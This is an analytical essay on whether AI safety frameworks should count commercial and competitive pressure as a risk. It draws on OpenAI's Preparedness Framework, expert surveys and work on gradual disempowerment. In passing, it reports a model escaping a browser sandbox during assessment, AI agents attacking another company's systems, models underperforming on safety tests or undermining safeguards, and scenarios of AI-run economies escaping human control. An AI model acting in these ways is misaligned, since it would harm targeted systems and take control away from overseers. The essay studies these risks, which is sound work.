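# Commercial and competitive pressure as a risk category in AI safety frameworks

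## What it means to treat commercial pressure as a risk

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out the safeguards it will apply as its most advanced models become capable of dangerous things. AI companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve, from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The dangers that come up most often are all model capabilities, namely the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, help carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI development by doing the research itself.

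The risk categories in AI safety frameworks do not include the money a model earns or the competition around it. There is a fairly simple case for adding them, or at least for having someone track them. Developers decide how long to test a model while customers wait and rivals release their own. Firms that buy the model also face competition when they decide how much of their work to hand over to it. If these pressures lead people to cut safeguards, or to hand over decisions they would otherwise make themselves, two equally capable models could carry quite different risks depending on the market they enter.

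### How a framework works

Under most frameworks, the developer tests a model for a dangerous capability, compares the result with a capability threshold (the level at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt), and applies the corresponding safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyber offence. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development. Testers use a version of the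 model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, because a determined attacker would also try to get the most out of it. An internal group of company leaders reviews the results and recommends what to do, and OpenAI's top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.

OpenAI went through the whole sequence in 2026 with a model called Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level and was pausing internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Astra then scored 100% on a benchmark of exploit-writing. Because it might have seen those problems in training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra also did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In an expert-led assessment, it broke out of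 a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical, said that the company had delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen the safeguards, and judged those safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that Astra was released two days later. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber abilities first. A more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, got the same rating in November, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only vetted customers can use it.

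Nothing in this sequence requires anyone to write down what the model will earn, or what each week of delay will cost.

### Risk categories and risk factors

Tired drivers cause many road deaths. In such cases, the collision is the event, the deaths are its consequence, and fatigue is a risk factor, meaning a condition that makes harm from other sources more likely or worse without being a harm itself. A risk category is a source of harm that a framework lists and assesses in its own right, with its own thresholds. Cyber offence, for example, is a risk category in most frameworks.

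Competitive pressure seems to cause harm mostly indirectly. A rival's product launch can lead to injury if a developer responds by skipping a test and its model then does something the test would have caught. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, treats competition as something that often works through other mechanisms (evaluation, access, the timing of release) and seldom starts a disaster by itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts race dynamics under "risk amplifiers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that a race to the bottom can make misuse, loss of control and economic disruption worse. The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead lists "competitive dynamics" as a risk in its own right, though its definition still relies on the release of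 unsafe systems.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "risk". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares two standard definitions. ISO 31000, the general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. Under the general definition, a company can properly list competition as a risk, but it will usually mean that a competitor might take its business. The safety concern is instead what the company might do to other people to keep that business. Under the safety definition, competition matters only through the harm it leads to.

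Pressure can be worth measuring even if it is called a factor. Many countries limit the hours a lorry driver may spend at the wheel and require a device in the cab to record them, because hours, unlike collisions, are easy to count in advance. OpenAI's framework already covers some abilities that "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could undermine safeguards, such as a model's ability to underperform on purpose in a safety test. Competition differs from these abilities because it is a property of the market, not of the model.

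Calling commercial pressure a risk category requires a plausible path from it to a severe harm, while calling it a risk factor requires reason to think that harm is more likely when the pressure is present and everything else is equal. For fatigue, decades of crashes provide that kind of evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that older high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, and that frontier AI may not be able to do the same, partly because some of the possible harms are irreversible. The evidence on competition therefore has to come from less direct sources.

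### Economic value and competitive pressure

"Commercial pressure" covers both economic value and competitive pressure, though one can exist without the other. Economic value is what a model is worth to its developer and users, in revenue, savings or advantage over rivals. Competitive pressure is the loss an actor expects if it is slower or more cautious than its rivals.

A monopolist can earn a lot from its model while facing little commercial pressure. Suppose only one company sells a model that thousands of businesses depend on. If it holds back the next version for two months, its customers complain but keep paying for the old one. In a price war, several companies sell nearly identical models at close to cost. None of them makes much money, and any that falls two months behind may lose its customers for good. A risk assessment based only on revenue would therefore flag the monopolist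 and miss the companies in the price war.

Commercial and competitive pressure both contribute, unevenly, to the cost of pausing, which is the revenue and competitive position a developer loses by delaying or withdrawing a model. Delaying a new model costs a monopolist little, but withdrawing one already on sale could cost it a lot of revenue, even without rivals. For a firm in a price war, a short delay may be more dangerous than a withdrawal, because its customers leave during the delay.

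Pressure can also come from competition for something other than sales. In its Charter, an early statement of principles, OpenAI said it was concerned that late-stage work on artificial general intelligence could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". This would be a race to build the first systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it would stop competing and help if a careful project came close to building such systems before it did. States can also race for military or diplomatic advantage, and that pressure would not appear in any company's accounts.

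### The developer's route

Commercial pressure could lead to harm through developers or users. Developers may respond to it by shortening testing or weakening safeguards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the usual version, in which one company reduces its safety testing to release sooner and others come under pressure to match it. Or a competitor announces a breakthrough, and the others cut short their planned evaluations to rush out their own releases.

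Safeguards take enough time and computing power to make this temptation believable. In the summer of 2026, after its AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks to strengthen its defences. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports substantial engineering work, significant delays to research, and a new monitoring system that adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's safety requirements slow its releases. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that a further pause, in September, came "at a real competitive cost", and complains that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers hold themselves to comparable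 standards. OpenAI was arguing for shared standards when it wrote this, so it had a reason to stress how much the pause set it back. It also did pause, which would be unexpected if competition alone drove its decisions.

Commercial pressure can affect a developer's decisions even when the developer follows its framework, because frameworks leave a good deal to judgement. Under OpenAI's framework, people decide whether a model has crossed a threshold by a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. People also judge how much more testing to do and when the safeguards are good enough. If they are losing customers, they might settle doubtful cases a little differently than they otherwise would, and they might not notice.

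What makes such decisions a matter for anyone else is an externality, a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Some invented numbers help to separate it from competition. Suppose a month's extra testing would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by half a percentage point. In expectation this saves $500 million. Suppose the developer would end up paying for a fifth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost trade, so that the month is worth $100 million to it. In general, with *r* for the reduction in probability, *D* for the damage, *s* for the developer's share of it and *C* for its cost of pausing, a developer that looks only to its own interest waits if

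*s* × *r* × *D* > *C*

With no rivals, the developer might spend $50 million on the tests and lose little else, so it waits. Now add a close rival, to whom $250 million of business would move during the month. The cost of pausing rises to $300 million and the developer releases the model. Society would still have done better to wait, since the $250 million has only passed from one company to another. (A full account would also subtract what users lose by going without the model for a month, which might be a lot if it is good at medicine.)

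The externality exists even without a rival. A monopolist that would pay for only 5% of the damage values the month of delay at $25 million, so it also releases early. Evidence that developers give too little weight to other people's safety is therefore not by itself evidence that competition is the cause. For this reason, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a formal model of a race between developers, uses one term for the "hazard externality" and another for the contest.

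The same calculation shows how the result could change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* mentions liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems as things that can stop competition from reducing safety. Liability raises the developer's share of the damage, and in the example any share above 60% would make it wait. Coordination keeps the rival from releasing first. If customers prefer a well-tested model, the developer that waits may even gain business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims to have seen something like this in hiring. Recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice and told the companies they had turned down, which then took an interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, but grants that commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is "very real". Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism makes sense,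 and it means that we can't tell from the existence of competition alone whether it will reduce safety or improve it.

### The user's route

Competitive pressure leads the firms and states that use AI to delegate, which means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that a person would otherwise make or approve. A bank that has a person check every loan is slower and more expensive to run than one that doesn't. An army that waits for an officer's approval may fear an enemy that doesn't wait. Each handover may be sensible for whoever makes it, but people could lose much of their say over what happens without anyone having chosen that. BusinessToday's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's chief executive rejects a gradual handover of control to AI and thinks preventing one requires taking competitive pressures into account.

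This could happen even if every model passed its tests, every model stayed below every threshold, including the one for cyber offence, and no developer cut corners. A framework that works perfectly on the developer's route might therefore do nothing to prevent this.

The evidence for the two routes also differs. A small number of companies build frontier models, and they leave a partial record of what they tested, delayed and released. Delegation to AI is spread over many ordinary decisions in firms and government offices, few of which anyone writes down. Delegation also has an obvious explanation other than competition, which is that the AI does the job well and cheaply. A firm with no competitors would hand over some decisions for that reason alone. Good evidence that developers rush would therefore do little to explain why a hospital lets software decide which patients to see first. Rising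 use of AI in hospitals is also no evidence that developers rush. The two routes are still connected, because a model brings in more revenue as more customers depend on it, and its developer then stands to lose more by withdrawing it.

### Three questions about the pressure

Whether frameworks should track commercial pressure comes down to three separate questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

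Developers and users clearly have competitors. Showing that commercial pressure is real requires evidence that competition changes how they act in ways that make harm more likely. It isn't enough to show that they complain about competition or cite it as an excuse.

Commercial pressure is worth treating as a separate risk only if it sometimes varies independently of capability. More capable models tend to earn more and attract more rivals, and if pressure simply rose in step with capability, measuring it would repeat the results of capability tests less accurately. But two developers might each hold a model at the Critical cyber level, one with its nearest rival a year behind and the other with three rivals about to launch. If the second developer is more likely to release with weak safeguards, the capability tests have missed a difference in risk.

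Commercial pressure may be hard for a framework to address. A driver's logbook works because someone other than the driver can take the lorry off the road, but developers write their own frameworks. A rule that demanded more caution as competition grew would bind a company most tightly when following it cost the most. Developers have even less control when the pressure falls on users. A developer can restrict what its model does or whom it sells to, but a bank or an army makes its own decisions about what to delegate and can buy from someone else.

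## How safety frameworks, risk catalogues and experts classify competition

Catalogues of AI risks usually include competition, while companies' safety frameworks generally leave it out. This is partly because a catalogue can include any published concern without committing anyone to act on it, whereas a company that adds a category to its framework has to find a way to test for it and decide in advance what to do if the results are bad.

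### What the catalogues list

The MIT AI Risk Repository, by Peter Slattery and colleagues, collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts most of them into 24 subdomains. Competitive dynamics is subdomain 6.4, under socioeconomic and environmental harms. The Repository defines it as developers or states racing to build and use AI for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reproduces this definition. The Repository classifies the delegation of decisions to AI separately, under human-computer interaction.

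A 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks and colleagues also lists competitive deployment alongside malicious use and organisational failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* draws on this overview.

### What the company frameworks leave out

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has explained why frameworks cover so few risks. It thinks they are most useful for risks that meet four conditions. First, the model adds to the risk beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already allow. Second, the harm would be severe and large in scale, for instance tens of billions of dollars in damage. Third, there is a credible, even if unlikely, path to that harm. Fourth, the harm could happen too suddenly for anyone to react, or be impossible to undo.

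The Forum sees a consensus forming around three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour by AI systems, including rapid self-improvement. Every member's framework covers at least two of them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all revised their lists of risks by the time the Forum wrote this, but competition was still not one of the three.

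The Forum points out that many developers also have broader risk policies, so a company that leaves competition out of its framework might still address it there. But people whose job is to protect the company's business might well respond to competition by recommending an earlier release.

OpenAI has two frameworks, and neither has a category for competition. The categories in the Preparedness Framework cover things a model might do or help someone do. The framework tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities. It also has five "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but has not yet given full thresholds: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

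The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is meant to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its four risk categories are cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four that the EU Code names. The Code also follows the EU's AI Act in tying systemic risk to a model's most advanced capabilities, which makes competition, a property of the market, hard to classify as a systemic risk. Some laws do consider revenue or numbers of users, but they use them to decide which developers or models to cover. OpenAI lists "market analyses" among the sources for its risk assessments but doesn't explain what they cover or how they could change the outcome.

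The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower threshold, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It still leaves out competition, so the size of the harm is probably not the reason for the exclusion.

Competition also gives the frameworks a reason for flexibility. The Frontier Model Forum describes two baselines for judging risk. A developer can use a fixed historical standard, which may hold it back if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Or it can assess how much risk its model adds to what is already available, which allows "risk creep", where each risky release makes the next one look more acceptable. OpenAI's framework has a competitor clause, which lets it lower its safeguards when a rival has released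 a comparable model with weaker ones. Under provisions like these, a rival's behaviour can loosen the requirements but never tighten them. Anthropic dropped a prominent safety pledge in 2026 partly on competitive grounds.

OpenAI also sees benefits in competition, which gives it a reason to resist a category for it. In its statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI credits commercial competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the same statement as favouring a market in which many companies can succeed over a race with one winner. This argument has some merit, because merging all the developers into one would end the race but leave a single company in control of the technology.

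Still, the benefits of competition alone can't justify excluding it as a risk category. OpenAI introduces its biological category with a mention of discoveries and cures, and its cyber category with a mention of protecting vulnerable systems. It tracks these capabilities because they are both useful and dangerous.

### Whether OpenAI has replaced its framework

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company has since announced a rewrite. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August 2026 that the work was under way after Astra had come close to the Critical cyber threshold. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document much of which dates from 2023. OpenAI described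 stronger monitoring, earlier safeguards and more computing power for understanding how its systems reason, but no changes that address the market.

OpenAI does not seem to have released a rewritten version of its April 2025 framework by the end of November. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, gave early guidelines for structured safety arguments and said the company was still working on a framework to codify them. On 27 October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still used the April 2025 version to explain a new model's rating. OpenAI's practice has clearly moved ahead of its published text, since in November it described a new set of safety reviews covering every stage from training to release. But the April 2025 criteria remain the most recent available for deciding what belongs in the framework.

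### OpenAI's five criteria applied to commercial pressure

According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk from it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Four of these criteria closely match the Frontier Model Forum's features, and the fifth, measurability, is an addition. The criteria apply only to capabilities, so they exclude commercial pressure, which isn't something a model can do. That seems a poor reason not to apply them to commercial pressure, since they cover things worth knowing about any danger.

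OpenAI counts a risk as plausible if someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm. Commercial pressure meets this criterion because a rival's launch could lead a developer to drop its tests, and an attacker could then use the poorly tested model against a power grid. The criterion doesn't measure how often a rival's launch makes a developer drop its tests, which is the step that most needs evidence.

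Commercial pressure does worse on measurability. OpenAI requires evaluations that closely track the potential for the severe harm. A test of exploit-writing has the model do roughly what an attacker would ask of it, so a high score is fairly direct evidence of danger. Revenue, or the number of months since a rival's last release, is easy to count, but any harm depends on whether people respond by shortening the testing, and some will not. Until someone shows that safeguards get weaker as these numbers rise, commercial pressure fails this criterion because of its own weakness as a candidate.

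Whether commercial pressure counts as severe depends on the model a developer rushes out. Rushing out a weak model would probably cause embarrassment at worst, while rushing out one at the Critical cyber level could cause a disaster large enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Commercial pressure therefore meets the severity criterion through its effect on developers, but only because of risks in categories that OpenAI already tracks.

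On the user's route, there may be no deaths or financial losses. People could lose most of their influence over society through many separate replacements by AI, a process known as gradual disempowerment, and stay alive and fairly well off throughout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* defines permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, and of any realistic way to restore it, possibly even while people survive and prosper materially. If such a loss would be a catastrophe, OpenAI's definition of severe harm is too narrow.

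An outcome is net new if people could not bring it about, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021. This criterion sensibly excludes harms that a search engine could already enable, but it isn't suited to judging causes. Companies were rushing products to market long before 2021, yet that pressure could contribute to a net new outcome, such as an attack by a badly guarded model that finds unknown flaws in hardened systems on its own. Similarly, tiredness in lorry drivers is treated as a risk even though people were tired long before there were lorries.

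Finally, OpenAI requires that the harm be felt at once or have no feasible remedy. The developer's route meets this requirement because the attack that follows from a bad release could do its damage in hours. This holds even though pressure on a developer builds up over months and the developer can still run the test it skipped if nothing has gone wrong yet.

The user's route is harder to defend here because firms hand over decisions one at a time, and a bank that regrets replacing its loan officers can hire some back, at least for a few years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* similarly argues that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still have the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

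OpenAI has good reason to focus on sudden harms, because slow ones leave time to respond. But that time only helps if someone is watching and a response is still possible once the harm has become obvious. A bank whose loan officers have all retired may not be able to afford to hire new ones if its competitors never replaced theirs. Suddenness is therefore a reasonable criterion for deciding when to halt a model, but a much less reasonable one for deciding what to monitor.

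A published framework can also include a risk that has no mature tests. When OpenAI introduced the criteria, it moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework and covered it instead through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Persuasion later returned in the *Frontier Governance Framework* as harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this category exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may often work better than evaluation beforehand. Developers could add commercial pressure in the same way if a regulator asked for it.

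OpenAI's Research Categories offer another way to classify commercial pressure. OpenAI uses them for capabilities that nobody can yet measure rigorously and for those that could weaken other safeguards, and commercial pressure resembles both. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI's options include assuming a conservative upper bound on what it can do. If a model that has reached High or Critical in a Tracked Category might undermine its safeguards, the case for those safeguards has to account for that possibility. Both responses require stronger evidence about some other danger. A framework could likewise require stronger evidence from a developer under heavy commercial pressure, without treating pressure as if it had a dangerous level of its own.

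### Category or amplifier

The MIT Repository gives competition its own subdomain, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats it as an amplifier of other risks. This distinction seems hard to maintain in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* leans towards the amplifier view, but its summary lists competitive deployment as one of four pathways to catastrophe, alongside misaligned AI, harmful use and organisational failure.

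The main argument against a separate category is that it invites double counting. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a developer releases half its models under heavy competitive pressure. Each release has a 6% chance of leading to a serious cyberattack if there is pressure and a 2% chance if there isn't. The average chance per release is then

0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 2% = 4%

Someone compiling a catalogue might record a 4% risk under cyberattacks and another 3% under competition, for the chance that a release is both made under pressure and followed by an attack. The catalogue would then seem to contain a 7% risk, but the 3% is already included in the 4%.

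Even the 3% overstates competition's effect. Without competitive pressure, every release would have a 2% chance of leading to an attack, so the average would fall from 4% to 2%. Competition therefore accounts for only two of those three percentage points, and the third would exist anyway. The contributions of different factors also don't have to add up to the total. If an attack requires both a rushed release and poor security, removing either one prevents it, so each factor accounts for the whole risk of that attack.

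*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* gives the general rule. If *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on are the losses in different domains, measured in the same units and over the same period, then

expected total loss = E[*L*₁] + E[*L*₂] + …

This holds even if the losses tend to occur together, but only if no loss is counted twice. A category for competition would almost certainly cause double counting on the developer's route.

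The same paper also warns of the opposite error. An estimate made for one domain in isolation can be wrong when domains interact. Suppose an analyst estimates the risk of a cyberattack assuming that the developer will finish every planned test. In the example above, if unhurried releases are the ones with complete testing, the analyst will arrive at 2%, half the true figure. Leaving competition out avoids double counting, but may omit its effect entirely.

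Double counting also matters less if nobody adds up the entries. A catalogue may exist simply to ensure that someone is responsible for each danger, and a factor that belongs partly to every category can easily end up with no one responsible for it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "accountability sink" for a responsibility shared by so many actors that none of them really holds it. A company could avoid both double counting and this gap in responsibility by having one team assess commercial pressure and requiring the teams for cyber, biology and the other categories to use its findings. The pressure would then affect each estimate without being added to the total as a separate item.

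That arrangement suits the developer's route, where the eventual harm already has a category, but not the user's route. A gradual loss of influence is not a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and it could happen without any model escaping its developer's control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* similarly argues that a gradual loss of agency needs separate treatment, because most of the pathways it describes go through an acute catastrophe followed by a failure to recover. The harm from a gradual loss would be disempowerment, with competition as one of its possible causes, so the case for a new category is stronger for delegation than for competition itself.

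### Economic value as something to track

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for safety frameworks to track a model's economic value alongside its capabilities. The idea is a fairly small step from the worries many people have expressed about racing, but they don't appear to have proposed a specific quantity for developers to record.

A capability rating can leave out how much firms depend on a model. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026, put it at the Critical cyber level, the same as GPT-6 Astra, and kept the protections it had built for Astra. Help Net Security reports OpenAI's claim that Terra matches Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks at one-tenth of the price per token (the small chunks of text by which developers charge). One use OpenAI suggests is reading incoming invoices and entering the details into accounting software. At that price, businesses could give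 Terra many routine jobs for which Astra would be too expensive. This doesn't make Terra more dangerous to release, and the protections may work equally well for both, but firms may come to depend on the two models to very different degrees despite their shared rating.

One of OpenAI's existing thresholds comes close to a measure of economic value. A model reaches the High level for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. That effect could be given a monetary value. OpenAI uses the threshold because faster AI research might get ahead of its safety work, and doesn't consider that a model this useful would also be costly to switch off. But the threshold shows that a framework can take into account how useful a model is to its developer.

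OpenAI's more recent proposals address competition without measuring it. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes a plan for common limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The shared benchmarks would include perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If every developer had to stop at the same points, stopping would put each at less of a disadvantage. But the plan depends on most developers joining, and perplexity does not measure the competitive pressure on a developer if some don't.

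### How severe experts think competition is

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the most direct evidence of how experts rate competition against other AI risks. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

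For each of the Repository's 24 risks, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harm on the scale of a civilisation to things like democratic norms. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments keep up their current practices but do nothing further about AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address them. The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were:

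| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Probability with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 11% |
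| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% | between 5% and 10% |

The experts consider competition a serious danger, about as severe as the ones that frameworks already cover. Its mean severity score of 3.49 is halfway between "substantial" and "severe" harm. The order within the table means very little, since the severity scores are nearly identical and the intervals overlap. Power centralization, for instance, scores slightly lower than competition on severity but slightly higher on the probability of catastrophe.

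With mitigation, the estimate for competition falls by more than half, from 16.6% to about 7%, while those for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fall by a little over two-fifths. The researchers offer several possible reasons for the larger falls. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce or that mitigation is already under way, or the estimates may have had more room to drop. More room can't fully explain the fall for competition, because its estimate started lower than the one for dangerous capabilities and fell by about as many percentage points.

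Another possible reason is that the scenario assumes organisations and governments make sensible efforts to address AI risks. The usual worry about competition is that they won't, because each is afraid of falling behind. An expert who accepts the assumption is therefore treating much of the problem as solved. The 7% may be a better guide to a world in which developers cooperate than to how hard that cooperation would be to achieve.

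The researchers describe these probabilities as summaries of expert opinion, not calibrated frequencies, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. The 95% intervals come from resampling the panel's answers, so they measure how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, not whether those experts are right. The panel consists of AI risk specialists with no established record of accurate forecasting. The researchers also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with such a record do, and that those who volunteer for a survey like this may be more worried than their colleagues.

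The ratings for competition also come only from people who said they knew about it. When all the experts were asked to name the three risks that concerned them most, competition was not in the top five, which were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and, tied at 21.6%, loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities. The difference could be because specialists exaggerate their own subject or because everyone else underrates it.

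The definition of catastrophe also makes the figures harder to interpret. Either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, and the financial loss is far more likely. Two experts who both answered 15% could therefore have been thinking of very different events. In a pilot, the researchers had set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but they raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

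Double counting is a problem here too. An expert who imagines a company rushing out a model that then helps someone make a biological weapon could count the disaster under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, or weapons and cyberattacks. The Repository puts each risk in the subdomain that fits best but doesn't claim that the subdomains are mutually exclusive, and the study didn't estimate the probability that at least one catastrophe occurs. The researchers treat competition partly as a condition that makes caution a disadvantage for developers and gives them a reason to press governments for weaker rules. The 16.6% can't be read as a risk that competition adds to the others, because some of the same imagined disasters are probably in the other rows of the table.

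## The argument that competition leads people to hand decisions to AI

The user's route rests mostly on argument, because no society has yet lost its influence to AI one decision at a time. Several researchers developed the argument between 2019 and 2025. Their stories differ a good deal, but most of them go through the same steps:

1. AI becomes cheaper or faster than people at some kind of decision, and good enough that someone would consider letting it decide.
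2. Having a person review the AI's decisions costs time and money.
3. Whoever drops the review gains an advantage over those who keep it.
4. Rivals either copy them or shrink.
5. People come to depend on the AI, so taking the decisions back becomes costly.
6. As this happens to more and more decisions, people lose much of their influence over society, although nobody chose that outcome.

### Who argued for each step

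Dafoe (2020) makes the most general version of the argument in *AI Governance*, an essay on how societies might manage the arrival of advanced AI. He starts with developers who cut corners on safety because they are racing, then extends the reasoning beyond safety. Intense competition gives people a reason to sacrifice any human value that reduces their competitive performance. He calls this value erosion, and suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy and relative equality. Human review of AI decisions fits the pattern, since people may want a say even when it slows decisions down.

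*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how human review of an AI's work might disappear. At first, people check the work carefully. After months or years without needing to correct it, the company stops checking to save money, then gives the AI vaguer tasks. A company that used to write detailed briefs for its advertisements might just ask for another campaign like the ones that worked, and give the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire so that it can carry out its plans. This account is more believable than one about careless managers, because a long record without mistakes is evidence that the AI is reliable. But that record is much weaker evidence about the new, vaguer tasks.

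Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why keeping people involved would be expensive. A human expert needs years of training and can't be copied, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night. Employers also pay social security contributions and meet minimum wages and safety standards for human staff, but have few equivalent costs for AI. They expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions about investments and supply chains, so a company that kept strict human oversight might become uncompetitive.

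*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, gives the most detailed story of rivals copying each other. In it, companies buy software that helps managers make profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with each other because they negotiate faster, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Some countries loosen their rules to attract these companies and grow rich, so stricter countries loosen theirs too or lose importance.

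Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves. Both versions end the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else may be easier than persuading one member to leave it. If he is right that automation works like this, one cautious company would change very little.

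The same reasoning applies to states. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano says that some states may try to slow down, but he expects them to fall behind quickly, both economically and militarily. Decisions can also shift to AI without anyone deliberately copying a rival. Hendrycks argues that natural selection works on anything that varies, gets copied and differs in success, including companies and AI systems. Firms that insist on human review may never abandon it, but if they shrink while others grow, they will make fewer of the decisions.

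Several of these writers think the change would be hard to undo. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AI could become embedded in society in ways people can't reverse. Kulveit and colleagues add that the process could begin before AI is good enough to do the work, because few people will spend years learning a skill they expect a machine to replace. A firm that later wants its human experts back may find there aren't any. In one of Critch's scenarios, governments can't shut down the production web without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive.

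Kulveit and colleagues supply most of the argument for the final step, from many separate handovers to a general loss of influence. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Labour has earned about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so firms have to hire people and sell them things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Voting and boycotts also give people influence, but they think this dependence matters more, and that we tend to overlook it because we have never lived without it. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, the dependence goes away. Companies could then use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to use the influence they still have.

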